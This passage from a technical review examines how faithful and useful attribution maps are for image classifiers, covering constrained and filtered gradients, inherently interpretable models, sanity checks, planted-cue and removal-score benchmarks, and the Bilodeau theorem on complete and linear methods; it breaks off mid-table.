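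Much therefore depends on the training objective. For two classes, with images $\mu$ labelled $y = 1$ and images $\nu$ labelled $y = -1$, Serrurier and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[f(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[(m - y f(x))_+\big].$$

The first two terms reward a wide gap between the classes' average scores, and the last penalises images on the wrong side or within a margin $m$ of it. Since the score can't rise faster than the image changes, the widest possible gap equals the smallest average change that would turn the images of one class into those of the other. Finding this smallest change is an optimal transport problem, and its solution pairs images across the two classes.

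Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for the best possible $f$, the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes don't overlap and the margin is small enough, the point $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$ also lies on the boundary between them. For example, if images have two pixels, with one class at $(3, 0)$ and the other at $(-3, 0)$, the best score is $f(x) = x_1$. At the first point, the score is 3 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the gradient 3 times from that point gives $(0, 0)$, on the boundary, and subtracting it 6 times gives $(-3, 0)$, the other class.

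If a Saliency map of such a network keeps its signs, it therefore shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to create a counterfactual image of the other class. For two classes of fox, this might mean reshaping an ear. The same attribution method could then supply "what" information for one network and not for another, as Fel's hypothesis requires, though the usual Saliency display discards the signs. Following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5, but the changes were less clear on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this is because a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of its 1,000 classes.

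On ImageNet, the researchers measured faithfulness with μFidelity, which replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's score with the total importance the explanation assigns to those pixels. When the pixels were replaced with noise, Saliency's μFidelity was 0.240 for a constrained ResNet-50 and 0.004 for an ordinary one. Grad-CAM did slightly worse on the constrained network (0.029) than on the ordinary one (0.046), and SmoothGrad scored about zero on both. The SmoothGrad result is puzzling because the paper also describes the SmoothGrad and Saliency maps of constrained networks as almost the same.

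The constrained ResNet-50 classified 67 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the ordinary one. A version with twice as many weights reached 70 per cent. Training took three to six times as long. A success with this network would not show that a network as accurate as the ordinary one can be easier to explain.

The constrained network's maps matched the ClickMe maps even more closely than a harmonized ResNet-50's maps did, although the constrained network was trained without human maps. Serrurier and colleagues call this comparison a large-scale human experiment, but the participants had marked important parts of photographs and were not asked to predict the network's answers.

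Adversarial training also makes networks resistant to small changes, by including attacked images in the training set. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that robust networks in general have clearer Saliency maps, and that the link is exact for linear models. It is easy to see why. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, and the smallest change that brings the score to zero has length

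$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Among images of equal size, the model is therefore most robust where its gradient most resembles the image. Deep networks follow this only roughly, and more closely the more linear they are. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that robust networks rely mainly on features that survive small changes, so attacks on them tend to produce recognisable features of the wrong class.

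A gradient that resembles the image isn't necessarily informative. A saliency map that reproduced a whole fox would be easy to recognise but wouldn't show which part of the fox mattered to the network's decision. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* showed people maps from both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but it collected only ratings and preferences.

### Filtering out noise that comes from the architecture

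Smilkov and colleagues did not settle whether the specks in a gradient map reflect how the network works or are an artefact. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced many of the specks to particular layers. They used a Fourier transform to separate fine detail from coarse patterns and found that gradient methods produce more fine detail than methods such as Occlusion, which use only the network's output.

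In a ResNet-50, the fine detail increases sharply at the max-pooling layers. Max-pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest in each small block. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, the cell that held the largest number receives all of it and its neighbours receive nothing, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which shares the gradient among the cells, reduced the detail. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so this part of the noise can't come from strange cues the network learned in training.

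Their repair, FORGrad, removes all detail above a cut-off frequency $\sigma$ from the gradient before computing the map. For each network and attribution method, they choose the cut-off that has the highest average value of Insertion minus Deletion on 1,280 images, then test it on other images. Filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as unfiltered ones, so the discarded detail carried little information about the score. The table gives the results on a ResNet-50 for the six methods from the fox task. Higher scores are better.

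| Method | Insertion minus Deletion | After filtering | μFidelity | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – | 0.39 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 0.40 | – |

The gains were large on the score the researchers used to set the cut-off, but there was no gain on the other score. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this difference to a bias in μFidelity, which gives even random maps higher scores if they contain more fine detail. The improvement was also smaller for vision transformers. None of these tests involved human participants.

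This defect is incidental, since filtering the gradient or changing the pooling layer reduces it. It can't explain the fox result, because Occlusion and Grad-CAM suffer less from this noise than the pure gradient methods, yet the people who used them were the least accurate on the foxes. Filtering seems more likely to help with the huskies, where specks broke up the snowy background, but it might do harm on the leaves. One of the best cut-offs was 10 cycles per image, which blurs anything much narrower than a twentieth of the picture, probably including most leaf veins.

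### Models built to be explained

Harmonized and 1-Lipschitz networks still need a separate procedure to explain them. Another approach makes the explanation part of the model's computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues do this for text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They argue that standard training doesn't guarantee the conditions that post-hoc methods depend on.

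Their argument starts from the fact that standard training rewards only correct predictions. Occlusion and SHAP need a model that responds sensibly when part of the input is missing, which is doubtful if no training example had parts missing. Gradient methods need a model that is nearly linear over the range of changes the user cares about. Otherwise they can mislead, as saliency did in the worked example by giving $x_2$ a score of zero. Concept-based methods have a similar problem because a pattern in the activations may not affect the output. Sparse autoencoders also find different patterns when trained from different random starting points.

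Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training ensures five things:

- The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output (nativeness).
- The explanation predicts how much the output changes when someone alters one of these quantities, to within a stated error $\xi$, so that $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$ (agreement).
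- Training covered alterations of that kind (validity).
- The human description of each quantity is accurate (interpretation).
- The quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder (coverage).

They built a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. An automatic system first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model then has a layer just before the output that makes the score of each possible word $y$ an exact sum,

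$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Extra penalties tie the concepts to their labels and keep the remainder small. During training the model fills in words hidden at random, so a missing word is a normal input. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests across model sizes, the cost of the concept layer didn't grow with scale.

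Madsen and colleagues grant that each of these post-hoc methods can in principle succeed on a standard model, but object that nothing ensures it will. Their argument is weaker than an impossibility result, and here too the limit depends on the combination of method and model. In their own model, the sum at the last step is exact, but the layers that compute the concepts remain as opaque as in any other network, and they don't claim otherwise.

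Their human study tested whether people recognise the concepts, not whether people can predict the model's behaviour. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) draws this distinction in general terms. Mathematics or measurements can show whether a model has a given formal property, but only a study with people can show whether they can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

Explanations built into a model can also be wrong. Tomczyk and colleagues examined five image classifiers that explain a decision by the parts of the object that supported it. Because vision transformers mix information between patches, evidence credited to a bird's beak may come from its wing. When the researchers made each classifier process the explained regions separately, accuracy on the 200 bird species fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Their own classifier, used in the bird pilot, keeps the parts separate from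 the start and lets them interact only in pairs, which appear in the explanation. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competitors.

This classifier is the only intervention described here whose developers measured how well people could predict the model. But the pilot changed the model and the explanation together, and the new explanation isn't post-hoc. Testing Fel's hypothesis would have required another group that saw Grad-CAM maps of the new classifier.

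## Tests without people: planted reasons and pixel removal

When people learn nothing from an attribution map, the map may be wrong about the classifier, or it may be right but not useful to them. Researchers can rarely tell which from experiments with people, because nobody knows what a network trained on photographs relies on. They have therefore built tests without participants. In some, they plant a reason for the network's decisions, so they know part of the right answer. In others, they erase the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measure how the output changes.

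### Scrambling the network's weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of an ImageNet network with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layers. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals.

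Saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM to bring out the stripes of the tiger cat. Those stripes may have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned, which weakens the researchers' case that a sharper map can show what a network responds to.

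For Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, the signs of the importances became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible. If black is coded as zero and is also the reference input, both methods give a black background zero importance whatever the weights are, so the object's shape always stays visible.

Edges can also appear in a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

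$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at places where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore gives a map that traces the edges.

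*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images used. If a photograph has only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence of a faulty method than they seem. The paper's experiments used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to classify different objects. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to classify, and these maps looked different from those of a random network. The method did as well as the plain gradient.

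Passing the test proves even less, since a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. Still, the result rules out one explanation of the fox experiment, because the maps people studied depended on the classifier, whether or not they were correct. None of the experiment's six methods behaves like Guided Backpropagation. Five gave maps that changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights or the training labels, though for two of these only the sign changed. The sixth, Occlusion, computes its map directly from the network's outputs.

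### Regions that cannot affect the answer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test called DiFull in which parts of the image cannot affect the output being explained. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and gave each photograph its own output, with no connections from the other three. A map for the top-left output is therefore wrong if it highlights any other photograph. They used the same class for the top-left and bottom-right photographs to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

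The gradient methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It averages the gradient over the whole grid to get a single weight for each pattern detector, so if a dog-nose detector raises the score in one corner, Grad-CAM highlights dog noses in every corner. RISE, which covers the image with random masks, gave noisy maps for about half the grids because it gives joint credit to pixels that happen to share a mask.

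Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient causes no error in some networks. A ResNet-50, the kind of network in the fox task, averages its last feature maps over all positions before the final layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing.

Guided Backpropagation does very well on DiFull although it failed the weight test, while Grad-CAM passed the weight test but does poorly on DiFull. DiFull checks only whether a map assigns importance to the forbidden photographs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure whether the importances inside the right photograph are correct, so a map could consist of meaningless specks there and still get a perfect score.

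They found many such specks when they gave the grids to an ordinary network, in which every photograph can affect every output. The gradient methods then spread positive importance almost evenly over the four photographs. For Integrated Gradients this weakness was incidental, since heavily blurring its maps made them better than Grad-CAM at picking out the right photograph. Blurring Gradient times Input maps helped in one type of network but not in another, apparently because the second type rescales its activations, which scrambles their signs.

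### Planted cues

Researchers need a classifier that has to use a known cue to test whether maps find the right evidence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two similar bird species and relabelled them at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then chose one of the two labels and altered part of every picture that had it, by blurring that part, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that labels more than 95 per cent of new pictures correctly must be using the alteration.

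The random labels are essential. In an earlier test by other researchers, dogs and birds each had their own background, and a correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also do well from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

They scored each map by the share of its total importance that fell in the region $F$ covered by the alteration:

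$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\Phi_i|}{\sum_i |\Phi_i|}$$

A correct map should score close to 100 per cent. Of 100 trained networks, 70 were accurate enough to test. The researchers compared Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently scored near 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent on regions that covered an average of 40 per cent of the picture, where a random map would have scored about 40 per cent. The methods often detected a watermark when it was there but missed its absence, even though that absence was the reason for the other label.

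Some of the importance assigned outside the region may be correct, because a network may have to compare a patch with its surroundings to notice that the patch is too bright. But this is unlikely to explain the errors on watermarks. The methods also showed little sign of tracking what the networks were learning. As a network became more accurate during training, and so more dependent on the alteration, the share of importance in the correct region rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks.

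*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on networks containing trojans, which had been trained to give a particular answer whenever a certain trigger appeared in the picture. A correct map would have the value 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The researchers measured the average distance from this ideal for each method's maps, for a simple edge detector, and for a blank map of zeros. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except Occlusion nearly always did worse than the blank map.

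A blank map is hard to beat on this measure. Suppose the trigger covers 5 per cent of the picture. The blank map is wrong by 1 on that 5 per cent, so its average error is 0.05. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an error of 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, although anyone who looked at it would see the trigger at once. Yet a map that highlighted only one pixel of the trigger would beat the blank map. The result shows that most maps assign a lot of unwarranted importance, but it doesn't show that a person couldn't use them to find the trigger.

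### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

People often want an explanation because they don't know which false cue a classifier may have picked up. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on planted cues and measured how well explanations would reveal a cue to someone who wasn't already looking for it. They tested attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of the training images that most influenced a decision. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a false cue when it didn't.

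This failure is broader than the one on the foxes because it includes explanations that are not maps, but it is not universal. In the husky experiment, Grad-CAM maps helped participants a great deal even though nobody had told them about the background. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. When a map correctly highlights a blurred background, the user still has to guess whether the blur, the colour or the scenery mattered.

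*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares the explanations of networks that rely on a false cue with those of networks that don't. A difference shows that the explanations carry some information about the cue. However, someone checking a classifier usually has no clean version to compare it with.

### A network with weights set by hand

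A trained network may not use every cue planted in its images. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that reached 100 per cent accuracy on images with planted objects at the centre and the edge, but ignored the ones at the centre. A map that left out the central objects would have been correct, but it would have failed a test that required all the planted objects to be included. This is less of a problem for the test by Zhou and colleagues, which requires the importance to stay inside the altered region but not to cover all of it.

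Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the network at all. They set its weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of each colour in an image and returns the most common colour, ignoring the background. The network is made of the same parts as an ordinary image classifier. To recognise a whole number $N$, for example, it uses

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big), \quad I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big).$$

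For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour:

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore counts equally, for the answer if it has the winning colour and against it otherwise.

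No method recovered this pattern completely. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often mixed up supporting and opposing ones, even for neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation found the supporting pixels but missed the opposing ones. The quality of LIME's maps depended on the software that cut the image into patches.

The background was almost black, with a colour value of 20 in all three channels. Integrated Gradients was much more precise when its reference input was this exact colour than when it was the customary pure black. This is because each pixel's importance includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for the background only if the reference matches it. Occlusion also improved when it filled in the true background colour. But a photograph has no colour that is known to mean "nothing here", so a user of an ordinary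 classifier can't look up the right reference.

### Why removal scores depend on the fill-in value

Deletion and Insertion don't require a planted cue, so researchers can use them on any network. However, nobody can remove a pixel from an image without putting something in its place. Consider a model with two pixels that looks for a dark one on the left and a bright one on the right, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

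$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$$

For the input $(0.1, 0.9)$, the score is 0.8. The table gives the score after one pixel has been replaced.

| Fill-in value | Left pixel replaced | Right pixel replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Only the right pixel seems to matter with a black fill, only the left with a white fill, and both equally with a grey fill, even though the model and the input are the same in all three rows. For the same reason, a map that correctly highlights a black cat gets a poor Deletion score if the test paints over the cat in black. A blurred copy of the image is a poor fill for a network that relies on colour, because blurring removes fine detail but leaves most of the colour.

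The altered images may also be unlike anything the network has seen. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding parts to their hand-built network that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked the attribution methods by each of three removal scores and correlated each ranking with the one based on the known truth, where a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

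| Score | With unpredictable responses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N came closest to the truth. It removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the total importance assigned to each set predicts the change in output. Insertion was worthless when the network reacted unpredictably and only moderately good otherwise, so unfamiliar images are not its only problem.

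Zhou and colleagues point out another problem with pixel removal. If an image contains two features and the network needs only one of them, removing either one alone has no effect, so the feature removed first gets a score of zero. To avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images, some researchers train a new network on the altered images and check whether its accuracy drops. But the new network may reach the same accuracy by using a different feature, which would lead researchers to wrongly conclude that the original network didn't need the one they removed.

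These problems add to the doubt about whether the normal Deletion scores on the foxes mean that the maps there were faithful.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent comparisons on ImageNet models still rely mainly on removal scores. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. For one vision transformer, the Deletion score of Integrated Gradients was 0.156 with black, 0.175 with the average colour and 0.227 with blur, so scores from papers that use different fill-ins are not comparable. The order of the ten methods hardly changed, though, so the choice among these three fill-ins matters less for ranking methods on that network.

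The order changed much more when the researchers switched to another team's procedure. That procedure uses blur for Insertion and black for Deletion, and keeps only 5,000 images that the network classifies with high confidence. The table gives the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, where higher is better.

| Method | All 50,000 images, average of three fill-ins | 5,000 selected images, mixed fill-ins |
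|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.496 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.486 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 |

ViT-CX and TIS remove patches from the image and observe the output. For each image, MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best removal scores. MDA scores worse than TIS on the first procedure and better on the second, which comes from MDA's developers.

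AHA, the method of Schinagl and colleagues, is a separate network trained to produce maps with good Deletion and Insertion scores. Its fastest form draws a map from the image and the class name without running the classifier. The researchers retrained a classifier to recognise sunglasses by a small white circle, but AHA, which they had trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle only after they adjusted it over several steps using the new classifier's outputs. A method can therefore have high removal scores on one network and still miss the real reason for a decision by a slightly different one.

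How negative importances are handled also affects the ranking of methods. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a blurred fill-in. When they ignored the signs, SmoothGrad had an Insertion minus Deletion score of 0.165 and Integrated Gradients had 0.080. When they counted only positive importances, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020, while Integrated Gradients barely changed, at 0.076.

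*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 15 methods and nine scores, using two networks and three collections of pictures (ImageNet, pets and flowers). The table gives averages over these settings for some of the methods. The pointing score is the share of pictures in which the most important pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares the map for the right class with the map for a random other class, and a value near 1 means the map barely changes with the class it is supposed to explain.

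| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation (one network only) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Saliency | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
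| Integrated Gradients, one noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| Integrated Gradients, average of 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Guided Backpropagation usually highlights the object but gives nearly the same map for every class, which agrees with the weight test from 2018. The last method in the table ranked first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. Its only differences from standard Integrated Gradients are that it starts from random noise instead of a black image and averages over 16 starts.

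Other researchers had used image generators to replace the straight line between reference and image with a path through more realistic pictures, and reported large gains. Kavak and Wachinger kept the end points and straightened the path. The straight version did significantly better in 43 of 96 comparisons and worse in 16. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from dropping the black reference, which is consistent with the result from the hand-built network.

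The removal scores may exaggerate this improvement. Kavak and Wachinger filled in removed pixels with the average colour of the training pictures, and random noise also averages to a medium grey. The test and the winning method therefore represent a missing pixel in similar ways, which is the kind of advantage Colin and colleagues warned about. But the method also leads on the pointing and class-similarity scores, which don't involve fill-in, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

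Even the best method still reached a correlation of only 0.21 on one of the nine scores, which works much like Sensitivity-N. Standard Integrated Gradients reached 0.02.

### What a correct map would leave open

Most of the failures in these tests are incidental, because another attribution method or another setting avoids them. Gradient methods don't make Grad-CAM's mistake on disconnected photographs, Occlusion beats the blank map, and Integrated Gradients improves with a better reference. The test with planted alterations comes closest to showing a general failure, since none of the five methods found them reliably. But five methods are a small sample, and newer ones might do better.

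Tests of this kind could not reveal an intrinsic limit of attribution maps, even if every existing method failed them. The researchers define the right answer as a region of the picture, so a perfect map always exists. It remains uncertain whether a method can find that region from the network alone, and whether people who see it would understand the network. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a map that exactly marked a blurred patch would get a perfect score without showing that the blur was what mattered.

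If a correct map didn't help people, but another kind of explanation helped the same people with the same classifier, that would be evidence against the whole family. The line-graph experiment had correct heatmaps, and they helped some participants. In the fox experiment, no map was known to be correct. Occlusion, the only method that beat the blank map, was among the least useful on the foxes. But a trojan trigger is a much simpler reason than whatever separates two kinds of fox in an ImageNet network, so Occlusion's maps may have been correct for the triggers but not for the foxes.

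## Theorems about what attribution scores can reveal

Tests with planted cues can show that existing attribution methods make mistakes, but someone could still invent a method that avoids them. A theorem can prove that no method in a given family avoids them.

### What completeness and linearity imply

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their main theorem for attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness. With several reference inputs, whose distribution is $\mu$, the importances must add up to the difference from their average output:

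$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

The other property is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the importance of feature $j$ must be the same as if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Occlusion isn't complete, as the worked example with three features showed.

Each property sounds reasonable, but together they fix the importances completely for any model that is a sum of this kind:

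$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f_j(X_j)$$

A feature's importance is the value of its function at the image minus the function's average value at the reference inputs. This importance does not depend on whether the function is increasing or decreasing at the image.

For the model $f(x) = x^2 - x$, the output at $x = 1$ is 0. At two equally weighted reference inputs, $\sqrt{0.75}$ and $-\sqrt{0.75}$ (about 0.87 and −0.87), the outputs are about −0.12 and 1.62, which average 0.75. The importance score of $x$ is therefore 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, so raising $x$ from 1 raises the output even though the score is negative.

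The score correctly measures a different quantity, the output at 1 minus the average output at the reference inputs, which is −0.75. Its sign also depends on which reference inputs the user picks. The score would be about +0.12 with $\sqrt{0.75}$ alone and about −1.62 with $-\sqrt{0.75}$ alone.

This model belongs to a family that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. With $n = 2$ and the reference inputs above, the sign is wrong whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which is about 31 per cent of draws.

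### The theorem and its proof

To make the result general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution map as a statistical test. The user wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in the image. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the models that fit the first hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ those that fit the alternative. A decision rule $h$ takes the attribution map and returns the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis. The quality of the rule is its performance on the least favourable model of each kind:

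$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))$$

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so the two numbers add up to 1 for anyone who ignores the map. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better:

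$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

The result needs two assumptions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range of $\delta$ around the image, as an all-black picture normally does. The class of models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave in the specified way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this, but linear models don't.

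The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the image but give the feature the same importance. The first can have any behaviour near the image, such as a rising output. Outside the range of $\delta$, its function continues as a straight line. The slope of this line has no effect near the image, but it changes the average output at the reference inputs, and therefore the importance, so it can be chosen to make the importance exactly zero. The same construction works for a second model with a falling output. Because the rule $h$ is applied to zero in both cases, it returns the same probability, $h(0)$. Specificity is then at most $1 - h(0)$ and sensitivity at most $h(0)$, so their sum can't exceed 1.

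A simple pair of such models is $|x - 0.5| - 0.5$ and its negative. With the image at 1 and the reference input at 0, both models output 0 at both points, so the importance is zero for both. But at 1, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling.

A score of zero therefore doesn't establish that a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an analysis of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took scores near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem shows only that the scores alone can't guarantee this conclusion, which may still be correct.

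The standard of success is strict, because a single pair of models with opposite behaviour and the same map makes a rule count as no better than guessing, even if the rule is right about every other model. Bilodeau and colleagues respond that there are infinitely many such pairs, and that errors in the family $ax^n - x$ are common on average. Neither argument shows that training on real data produces such models, so they also ran experiments.

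### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables of numbers, such as chemical measurements of wines or details of credit applications. The other three contained small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. Then they checked if attribution scores could predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

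SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images. The choice of reference input affected how well Integrated Gradients did, but the method was unreliable with both of the reference inputs the researchers tried.

The failure on tabular data is good evidence that the theorem applies to more than contrived functions. The image result is harder to interpret, because each feature was a single pixel. One pixel has very little influence on these networks, and changing it by less than 1 per cent of its range didn't alter the computed output. People usually look at regions of a heatmap rather than asking what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter, and the experiment didn't test whether the scores of whole regions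 are more informative.

### Gradients and direct queries as ways out

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can determine with certainty from the gradient whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for such small changes, because they still depend on the model's outputs at distant reference inputs. However, the proof relies on the definition of a derivative, so how small the changes must be depends on the model. A user who sees only the gradient doesn't know how large a change it is reliable for.

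*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation by how much a user learns about the model from it. If the model could be any differentiable function, neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations are informative, because a slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does elsewhere. They become informative once the user can assume that the model is robust or simple. This gives some theoretical support for changing the model, as harmonization and 1-Lipschitz training do, but it doesn't show that people would understand the resulting maps.

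Another way out is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a group of $p$ pixels affects the output, one can change them at random many times and watch for a response. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ queries detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$ with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

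$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

In their example, $L = 1$, the pixels change by up to 5 per cent and the user wants to detect a response of 1 per cent. The fraction in the inner brackets is then 0.4, and the formula gives these numbers of queries for a sensitivity of 90 per cent:

| Pixels in the group | Queries needed |
|---|---|
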